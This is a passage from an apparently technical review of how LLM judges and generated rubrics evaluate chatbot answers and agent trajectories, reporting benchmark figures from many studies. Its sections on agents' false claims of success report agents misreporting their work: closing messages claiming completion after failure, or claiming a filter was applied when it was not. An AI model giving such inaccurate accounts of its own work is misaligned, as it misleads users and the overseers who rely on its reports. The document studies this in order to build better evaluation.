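Only the DoorKey test involved an agent's behaviour, and it used short clips and a small judge. These studies don't give a developer a figure to apply to a new task, so it is better to run several wordings on the same trajectories and compare the success rates as well as the individual verdicts. On DoorKey, the success rate changed by nine points even though 91% of the verdicts agreed.

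### Combining several wordings

One possible remedy is to judge each case with several wordings and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues tried this on three datasets with human scores, combining the five wordings in four ways. The table gives the correlation with the human scores.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
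| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score that more than half the wordings gave | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, or the average if there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Averaging helped on all three datasets. Requiring more than half of the wordings to agree looks better still, but this method apparently leaves out the cases without such agreement, which are probably the hardest. When Subasic and colleagues used the average for those cases, the method did worse than simple averaging on two of the three datasets. Taking the most common score, the closest equivalent to a majority vote on Yes or No, did worse than the original wording on two datasets.

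Some of the gain may come from asking five times rather than from using five wordings. Subasic and colleagues didn't compare their method with five repeats of one prompt, and repeats can help when a judge is noisy. Yagubyan found that a single verdict matched the majority verdict of 50 repeats 86.6% of the time, and the majority verdict of 11 repeats matched it 95% of the time.

Five wordings also cost five times as much as one. To reduce the cost, Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict when the first verdict would differ from the majority, and used the other wordings only in those cases. They estimate that this takes about two calls per case instead of five, but they calculated this as if the majority would confirm every first verdict. On tasks with rating scales, the majority confirmed only 44% of first verdicts, which would bring the average closer to three calls. Training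 the model took about 370,000 examples, so the approach makes little sense for a single benchmark.

Voting may not help much with a yes-or-no success rate, because it produces a compromise between strict and lenient wordings that may not be accurate. In the DoorKey test, the terse and vague prompts would cancel each other out, so the result would depend on the base prompt and the two paraphrases. The published agreement figures imply that a majority vote of all five would pass about 25% of the clips, which is closer to the true 21% than the base prompt's 30% but further from it than Paraphrase A's rate.

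Voting works best when the errors are independent, as Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows with panels of different models. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

When nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

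Kohli tested different models rather than different wordings. The errors of five wordings given to one model could easily be more correlated than those of different models, because the model's knowledge and visual ability stay the same. If the correlation (φ) were 0.7, the five wordings would be worth only 1.3 independent votes.

Voting across wordings also can't correct for a criterion that all of them omit. None of the five DoorKey prompts mentions the green square, so with any of them the judge could wrongly count an opened door as success.

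## Whether generated criteria ask for the right things

The best evidence on how often generators leave out the criterion that decides a case suggests that they miss about half or more of the criteria careful people would write. That evidence comes from chatbot answers rather than agents.

### The same judge with three sets of criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already marked one as better. The instructions cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote a rubric without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. The rubrics include requirements that the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking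 tour for elderly people.

A judge model then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself from the instruction, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between the two rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
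| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 3 points from using a rubric it wrote itself and another 22 from using the human-written one. The gap between the two rubrics is nearly as large for the strong models as for GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable judge doesn't make up for a poor rubric.

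Even the small gain from a model's own rubric is doubtful. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five judges on the same pairs. The judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. Two did better with their own rubric and three did worse.

A further test shows that the fault lies mostly in the criteria rather than in how the judge applies them. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 of the pairs to two people, who chose the right answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Using the generated rubrics thus reduced people's accuracy about as much as the model's.

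### Missing, superfluous and over-rigid criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria from five published rubric-generation methods with human criteria. In this table, recall is the share of human criteria that at least one generated criterion matches.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Generated criteria that match no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
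| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Longer rubrics tend to cover more of the human criteria, but most of their extra length covers things outside those criteria. CheckEval has the best recall, probably because it starts from general criteria that people selected. Dhole and Agichtein saw a similar pattern in health questions, where generators captured the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria.

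The effect of a missing criterion is clearest when the instruction asks for something unrealistic. One user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and "handle all the cases". No short program can do this. The human rubric therefore required the answer to state that full coverage is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The generated rubric instead required the answer to handle all the cases. It also required specific software libraries and a specific programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned.

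| | Answer A: a partial converter that claims to handle every case | Answer B: explains that this is infeasible and offers a converter for a subset |
|---|---|---|
| Human rubric | Reject, because the claim of completeness is misleading | Accept, because the scope is honest |
| Generated rubric | Accept, because it passes the implementation checklist | Reject, because it is incomplete |

The generated rubric has all three kinds of fault. It lacks a criterion about feasibility, includes unnecessary ones about libraries, and applies "all the cases" too rigidly. The missing criterion is the most serious fault because without it the false claim counts in answer A's favour.

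The evidence on this example is somewhat muddled. In a separate list of judges' mistakes, Zhang and colleagues describe two answers to the same instruction, the second of which leaves its conversion logic as comments instead of working code. If these are the same two answers, there was some justification for a rubric that rejected answer B.

In a simpler case with the same structure, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that invented a rate of 3% passed and one that asked for the missing figure failed.

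Similar problems occur in agents' tasks. If an agent is asked to book a room at a hotel that is full, it should report this. A generated rubric that lists only the booking steps would fail an agent that did so and might pass one that booked a different hotel. The generator can't predict this problem from the task name, but a developer can add a standing instruction to the meta-prompt to cover impossible and underspecified tasks.

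In RubricBench, generated rubrics fell furthest short of human rubrics on safety tasks. Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3% of safety pairs correctly using rubrics from one generation method, compared with 91.3% using human rubrics. When the right response is a refusal, a checklist built from the user's request rewards the answer that complies most fully.

Unnecessary and overly rigid criteria are common in generated rubrics, but people write them too. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 732 generated criteria and 574 human ones from 1 to 5 for how necessary and how rigid they were. It gave 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones the lowest rating for necessity, and gave 12.8% and 7.7%, respectively, the highest rating for rigidity. The average ratings hardly differed between the two groups. Although these ratings come from a model, they suggest that unnecessary or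 overly rigid criteria explain less of the gap than missing criteria do.

### More attempts from the same information

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, neither generating more rubrics nor having the model revise its first one filled the gaps. Going from 4 sampled rubrics to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. With successive rounds of revision, Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0%, 58.6% and 58.2%.

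Adding human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight. Two human criteria therefore helped much more than a whole generated rubric. A developer with limited time has reason to write the one or two decisive criteria for each task by hand and generate the rest.

### How far the RubricBench gap applies elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that are hard to judge, because the instruction made complex demands, the worse answer looked better on the surface, or the reasoning contained errors that might not show in the final answer. A worse answer counted as looking better if, for example, it was at least 1.5 times as long or had neater formatting. This selection explains how some judges without a rubric could score below chance. The gap of 22 to 28 points is also probably larger than it would be on ordinary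 answers, where the better one often looks better too.

On less selective benchmarks, however, generated rubrics can lower a judge's scores. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, three general collections of answers with known preferences. The model averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own, so developers can't assume that any rubric is better than none. The study had no human rubrics for these benchmarks, so it doesn't show how generated rubrics compare with human ones there.

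The recall figures also depend on a strict matching rule. A generated criterion counts only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one. "Is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match "Does it mention concept X?", even though the two often give the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues label every unmatched criterion a hallucination, but some are sensible requirements that the annotators left out. A model did the matching, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

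The matching rule can change the measured overlap between generated and expert criteria severalfold. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and expert health rubrics and found an F1 of about 0.5 with one matching prompt and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading for legal answers, recommends treating an expert's rubric as a reference rather than the only right answer, and classifying the differences before counting any as errors. The accuracy gap is better evidence than the recall figures because it doesn't depend on how criteria are matched.

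Even with human rubrics, the best judges chose the wrong answer in about 15% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge recorded that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B for its better explanation. In another, both answers failed a mandatory criterion, and the judge picked the one that met more of the other criteria. A developer can prevent both mistakes by having the judge assess each criterion separately and a program combine the results, failing any answer that misses a mandatory criterion.

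Finally, the benchmark tests choices between two answers. A judge can pick the better of the two and still be wrong to call it a success, so these percentages don't estimate how often a yes-or-no verdict on an agent would be right.

### When detail helps a judge

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict RubricBench. It found that detailed instructions barely improve a judge. The study used eight datasets in which people had rated texts on 34 qualities, such as fluency and coherence, and gave the judges increasingly detailed instructions. For "logicality" in stories, the generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, and the next prompt added only the word "Logicality". The full rubric defined the word and described each score, from a story "full of absurd things" to one that fits common sense throughout.

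| Prompt | Correlation with human ratings, GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic quality | 0.414 | 0.299 | 0.256 |
| Name of the quality | 0.468 | 0.349 | 0.294 |
| Full rubric | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.352 |

Naming the quality to be judged helped GPT-4 Turbo, but defining it added almost nothing. On some qualities, the judge prompts did worse than a score that used no instructions and measured only how predictable each text was to the model. Murugadoss and colleagues found that this score correlated at 0.43 with human ratings of fluency, compared with about 0.31 for each of the three prompts.

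The two results are consistent because the added details differed in kind. A definition of "fluent" gives GPT-4 Turbo little new information. The human rubrics in RubricBench contain decisions about a particular task, such as whether the answer must ask for the missing interest rate. The judges apparently didn't infer these decisions on their own, so stating them made a large difference.

The exceptions in Murugadoss and colleagues' results support this reading. The full rubric helped most with unusual or complicated qualities. For harmlessness, the average correlation rose from 0.49 with the generic prompt to 0.75 with the quality's name and 0.93 with the full rubric. It also rose on step-by-step reasoning problems, from 0.29 to 0.35 and then 0.39. The models are old and the evidence covers only written text, but the distinction probably holds for current judges. *Quantifying the Statistical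 Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context to essay-scoring rubrics usually improved a GPT model's agreement with human raters.

This also helps explain why a judge gains so little from its own rubric. When a model writes a rubric from the instruction alone and then applies it, the rubric mostly states what the model could have inferred anyway. To write a more useful rubric, the generator needs information beyond the instruction.

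### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues take that information from human preferences. They argue that generated rubrics fail because they describe a good answer in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", which fit both answers in a close pair. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, looks for criteria that distinguish the two. It is named after support vector machines, which classify data by focusing on the cases closest to the boundary between two classes.

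The method builds one large collection of criteria and reuses it for every task:

1. GPT-OSS-120B receives an instruction, the answer that people preferred and the one they rejected. It proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better.
2. A program merges near-duplicates from all the pairs into a shared bank.
3. The judge compares both answers on each criterion. A small network learns which criteria suit which instructions, and each criterion also gets an overall weight.
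4. The program finds the pairs that these weights still get wrong or only just get right. For each of them, the model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and these harder pairs produce more criteria.
5. The program removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. The process runs for three rounds.

The score for answer A against answer B is:

F = Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ

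Here αᵢ measures how relevant criterion i is to the instruction, wᵢ is the criterion's overall weight, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the two answers on that criterion. The comparison is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise, plus 0.25 if A is better or minus 0.25 if B is better. The judge prefers A when F is positive.

Suppose the criterion "returns the text the user asked for" has α = 0.7 and w = 2, and only A meets it. Politeness has α = 0.3 and w = 1, and both answers are polite, but B is slightly more so. Then F = 0.7 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1 × 0.25, or about 1.68, so A wins easily. With equal weights, a few minor criteria like politeness could together outweigh the important one.

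For a new instruction, the method selects six criteria from a bank of 1,024 without seeing the answers. These are the results on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge:

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| The judge's own rubric | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, equal weights | 64.3% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, only the top criterion | 81.5% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, full method | 82.8% |
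| Human rubrics | 83.1% |

The full method narrows a 24.1-point gap to 0.3 points. Most of the benefit depends on knowing which criterion matters, since one well-chosen criterion did far better than six with equal weights. The same bank also worked with four other judge models, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

The method needs no human rubrics, but Sun and colleagues trained it on about 36,600 human preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of ranked chatbot answers. A bank learned from these answers also won't contain the end states of an agent's tasks.

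There are also reasons to doubt that the method would close the gap elsewhere. RubricBench draws partly on HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared text with the test sets, but the rest may still reflect similar instructions and tastes. On the three general benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, practically the same as the judge's 87.0% without a rubric.

Coding, science and mathematics tasks make up nearly half of RubricBench, but criteria classed under those subjects account for only 34 of the method's 45,693 recorded selections. The method apparently judged most of these tasks by general qualities. That worked well on this benchmark, but it seems risky when the judge has to decide whether a program runs.

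Sun and colleagues found that the bank has no criterion for whether an answer did the task at all. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the method rated a neat list of suggestions above the revised text. This would be the worst criterion to lack when measuring an agent's success rate. On safety tasks, the method scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics.

The human and learned rubrics were about equally accurate overall, but they disagreed on 26.8% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those. In one such pair, the human rubric favoured a long email with topics the user hadn't requested, while the learned rubric correctly favoured the short reply. When the two agreed, they were right in 798 of 840 pairs, or 95%. A developer with both rubrics could therefore accept the verdicts where they agree and have a person judge the rest.

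### Newer generators

More recent models haven't removed the problem. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% on RubricBench with its own rubrics and 61.1% without any. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 follow a much more elaborate procedure. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's sample answers from a weak model's. It then searches for missing requirements, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric might wrongly pass, and deletes criteria that the weak model's answers meet more often than the strong model's.

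On RubricBench this reached 59.8%, compared with 59.3% for a coding agent that could build the rubric in any way. These figures exclude pairs in which the rubric gave the two answers the same or similar scores.

The procedure did better when tested against expert rubrics in finance, law, health and other fields. Tkachenko and colleagues scored eight models' answers to each task with the generated rubric and the expert one, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.428 after two rounds of refinement. Refinement probably helped here because the sample answers added information about how models fail. But 0.428 is a modest correlation, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that an expert review every generated rubric.

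Rubrics can also be better at detecting bad answers than at confirming good ones. Skalnes and colleagues tested this on 105 health questions by editing answers from GPT-5.6 Terra. They had the model change each answer as little as possible so that it met every generated criterion, then checked it against the expert rubric:

transfer = net gain in expert criteria met / expert criteria not met before the edit

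If an answer missed four expert criteria and the edit fixed one without breaking any others, the transfer would be 0.25. Rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B led to no improvement, and those from Claude Opus 5 led to a small one. But editing the answers to fail every generated criterion lowered their expert scores substantially.

The second test is easier because an answer written to fail a whole rubric is likely to be bad in obvious ways. Still, the result suggests that an agent may meet every generated criterion and miss what an expert would require, which would make the measured success rate too high.

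The most encouraging recent results come from generators with expert guidance and access to facts. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write reusable principles for judging financial research. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes each rubric, looking up or calculating every expected value, and Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and checks the results. In one rubric, this review removed a requirement that wasn't in the question, which was to base every input on a primary company filing. It also moved points from an intermediate figure to the two ratios the user wanted.

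On three finance benchmarks, these rubrics gave the value experts expected in more criteria than any other generator's rubrics did, and in-house analysts preferred them in a blind review. Their scores followed the experts' about as closely as the best competing method's did, so the clearest benefit was factual accuracy.

Other ways of improving a rubric can make it too strict. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from sample answers because criteria written from a question alone tend to become generic or invented. It then makes the criteria harder, for example by turning "Is the code correct?" into a check that the code handles an edge case within a certain running time. Harder criteria are useful for training a model that already passes the easy ones. But if they were used to measure a success rate, an agent would fail for not meeting a standard that wasn't part of the task.

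Expert review can catch these faults, but experts can easily overlook a missing criterion when the rest of the list looks reasonable. To avoid this, annotators for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) wrote their own rubric and graded an answer with it before they saw the automated one. A developer can likewise write down what success requires for a sample of tasks before opening the generated prompt.

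## Judging what an agent did

A good criterion helps only if the judge can tell from the record whether the agent met it. This is harder with a trajectory than with a written answer, because the evidence may be missing or spread over dozens of steps, and the record often ends with the agent's own claim to have finished.

### How often judges of web agents are right

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' assessments with experts' assessments of agents' attempts at web tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating office records. Agents built on four models attempted 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, producing 1,302 trajectories. Six experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had repeated actions in a loop. Where two experts labelled the same trajectories,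 they agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

Lù and colleagues then ran 12 judges on the 1,106 trajectories in the test split. Nine of the judges used the same generic prompt, which included the question "Was the sequence of actions below successful in achieving the goal?" They received the user's goal, every action with the agent's reasoning, and the final page as a screenshot or a text outline of its elements.

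No judge reached a precision of 70%, so at least three in ten of each judge's passes were really failures. The most precise was GPT-4o with the page outline, at 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%. These are the success rates that it reported for each agent, next to those from the experts and from the benchmarks' own programmed checks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Programmed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
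| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The judge ranked the agents correctly, but it overestimated Qwen's success rate by 9.4 points and Llama's by only 0.5. Subtracting a fixed amount from every agent's score would therefore not have corrected the error.

### Programmed checks make mistakes too

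The programmed checks were too strict. Their precision was 83.8%, better than any judge's, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. In one task, an agent had to find the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the check rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name on its own. Errors like this also changed the ranking, since the checks put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

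The quality of a check depends on the task. On WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, the checks found 91.9% of the successes and marked no failed attempts as successes. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, they found one of the eight successes. In the smartphone study by Wang and colleagues, the checks for AndroidWorld, which read the state of the phone, had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 87.2%.

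Developers often measure a judge against such checks because the labels are free. That would have been badly misleading on these web tasks. A judge that agreed with the experts on every trajectory would score only 55.9% precision, because the checks rejected the rest of the trajectories that the experts considered successful. Nearly all of the 12 judges have higher precision than that when measured against the experts' labels.

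### Newer judges are stricter

The November 2026 comparison in *To Jev or Not to Jev* used 292 trajectories from the same test split. The judges saw each step's web address and action, the first 400 characters of the agent's reasoning, and a shortened outline of the final page, but no screenshots. The last column is the true success rate (32%) × recall / precision, calculated from the published figures.

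| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 26% |

These judges passed far fewer failures than the 2025 judges but missed between a third and two-thirds of the successes. A developer using any of them would therefore have underestimated the agents' success rate. Better models probably explain only part of the difference from the 2025 results, because the prompt was different too, and a judge without screenshots may have been unable to confirm some successes.

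The results also depend on the cutoff. Each judge gave a probability of success, and anything above 0.5 counted as a pass. The AUC was between 0.87 and 0.93, so the probabilities ranked the trajectories well, and a lower cutoff would have found more of the successes. Comparing judges at a single cutoff can also make one look better than it is. Kev-4B had the highest F1 at 0.5, but when its cutoff was raised to roughly match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell from 88.0% to 29.3%.

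Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because they were concerned with training data, where passing a failed attempt teaches an agent to repeat the failure. Precision is a poor measure for choosing a judge to compare agents. Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges, each a combination of a judging method and a model, and checked how closely each judge's ranking of agents matched the human ranking. The closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.00 with the judge's precision, compared with 0.90 for F1 and 0.87 for balanced accuracy.

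### An agent's claim to have finished

Judges often accept the agent's own account of what it did. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had applied it, and the judge repeated this.

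An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests how much judges rely on the agent's own account of what it did. The judge's precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 60.7% with only the agent's actions and reasoning.

Advani studied these false claims in customer-service agents from eight model families. A programmed check of the final database found 1,730 failures in 9,876 conversations. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success. The share was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 3% in telecom tasks, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, perhaps because the simulated telecom customer could check the result independently.

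Advani then tested whether judges could tell these false successes from real ones, and whether changing the prompt or the record helped. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Judge | Full record | Checklist added | Closing message removed | All agent text removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
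| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

Removing the closing message raised the AUC of four of the five judges, and the average gain across all five was 0.03. The checklist made no difference on average. The gain from removing the message could be chance, since an AUC from about 200 conversations has a standard error of roughly 0.04.

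The checklist was probably too generic to help. For example, one item was to verify that the agent had made all the required tool calls, but the checklist didn't list them. The task specification did list the expected actions, and the judges still did little better than guessing.

Poor judgment isn't the only possible explanation. Advani shortened long tool inputs and results before giving the conversations to a separate classifier. If the judges received the same shortened text, the detail that proved a failure may have been missing. The programmed check may also have rejected some valid successes, as the web checks did. Advani had people verify how the agents closed the conversations, but that doesn't test whether the check was right. All five judges are also old models now.

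A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the closing message better. Advani took conversations in which the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing message as a confident claim of success, leaving the actions unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%).

The record also contained clues that the judges missed. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It had some advantage, because Advani identified false successes partly by phrases such as "has been processed", which real successes don't always include. Its AUC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

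A judging prompt should specify what counts as proof, such as a confirmation page or a tool result that shows the change, and rule out the agent's own claim of success. A generic prompt that asks only whether the agent completed the task does neither. Warning judges that agents sometimes claim completion falsely isn't enough by itself. Advani tried such a warning, and no version of the prompt raised the AUC above 0.65. When the task is to change something, the agent's closing message is worth removing before the judge sees the record. The message has to stay when the task is to answer a question, because it contains the answer.

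### Long records

Judges do better when they are given more than the end of a trajectory. Wang and colleagues built a simple judging method with a short set of guidelines and varied how many screenshots the judge received.

| Judge model | Accuracy with the final screenshot only | Accuracy with 48 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 84.9% |
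| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Adding screenshots can make a judge less accurate, because it can process only so many pixels at a reasonable cost, so each screenshot has to be smaller. With the same total number of pixels, GPT-5-mini was 90.3% accurate with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 and 86.7% with 192.

Wang and colleagues also looked at cases in which at least four of five published judging methods gave the wrong verdict. They found 48 with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The most common cause, in 12 of them, was that the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed an earlier success. An agent that changes a setting and then returns to the home screen has usually completed its task, but one that opens a drawer and closes it again has failed if the drawer was meant to stay open. The prompt therefore has to specify whether success counts at any point or only at the end. A task name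 rarely makes this clear, so a generator that has only the name will either leave it out or guess.

Long text causes similar problems. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether one piece of work meets one criterion. People wrote the criteria, and Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The work is either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, or a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400. Scores on the benchmark are balanced accuracies, averaged over several kinds of criterion.

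| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge of each kind of work was about as accurate as a human annotator. The smaller Qwen model was almost as accurate as the best judge on reports but much less accurate on coding trajectories, so a judge that does well on short answers may not do well on an agent's record.

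Checking several criteria in one call uses fewer tokens than checking each one separately, but it can reduce accuracy. It made little difference on research reports, but on coding trajectories, every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy when a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Separate calls avoid this loss, but checking ten criteria on an average coding trajectory then takes about half a million tokens.

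Small errors also add up when an agent must meet every criterion. If a judge recognises each met criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the attempts that meet all ten criteria. A generated rubric with ten mandatory criteria could therefore fail most successful attempts even if every criterion is sensible, which is a good reason to make mandatory only what the task requires.

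### Hidden state

Sometimes the record doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. In 7 of the 48 cases where most methods failed with GPT-5-mini, the judge missed a change that the screenshots didn't show. The experts who labelled the web trajectories could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, but the judges couldn't.

The prompt should specify where the result will be visible and what the judge should answer if it isn't visible, such as "unclear". To write this, the generator needs a description of what the judge will see, which task names and even full task descriptions normally leave out. If the prompt doesn't cover results the judge can't see, the judge has to guess, or it answers No and counts some successes as failures.

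Giving the judge a different kind of evidence can also help, since a page outline can contain attributes that a screenshot doesn't show. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Lù and colleagues found that the outline gave higher recall than the screenshot (86.1% vs. 78.3%) but lower precision (61.5% vs. 64.5%). Providing both was no better overall than providing one.

When the environment is accessible, the most direct solution is to read the hidden state with code and leave the rest to the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check what changed in the environment and model judges to assess the trajectory.

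### Partial progress

A judge can mistake a nearly complete attempt for a success. In one shopping task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge concluded that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another task, an agent found the travel time that the user wanted but reported the task as impossible. The judge passed that attempt too.

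Some judges make this mistake much more than others. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis of shared failures, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, and found 78 cases, 71 of which were false passes. In 27 cases the judge accepted an incomplete result, and in another 27 it overlooked a constraint, such as the requirement that a parking lot be the nearest one.

Judges can also be too strict. Peng and colleagues found that judges sometimes count fragments of evidence as full compliance and sometimes add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding trajectories, where it often treated optional steps as mandatory, but lenient on research reports.

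A judging prompt should name the last step that success requires, give an example of an attempt that falls just short, and state that only the listed requirements count. If the task is to order cereal, the prompt would state that the agent must complete the order and that leaving the cereal in the cart is a failure. Generic prompts tend to describe the activity rather than its end point. For example, Sharony and colleagues' template uses the phrase "competent task progress".

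### Side effects

An agent can reach its goal but cause harmful side effects, for example by ordering several other products along with the one the user wanted. Lù and colleagues assess side effects separately from success, and their judges detected them poorly. The published rates imply that the experts found possible side effects in 72 of the 1,106 trajectories. GPT-4o with the page outline caught 66 of these but flagged about 860 trajectories in total, more than three-quarters of the set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged far fewer but caught only about a third of the 72.

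The newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were little better at detecting side effects, with F1 scores between 27% and 34%, although there were only 19 real cases. They were good at detecting agents stuck in a loop, with F1 scores between 84% and 90%. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but recognising a side effect requires knowing what the user would have minded.

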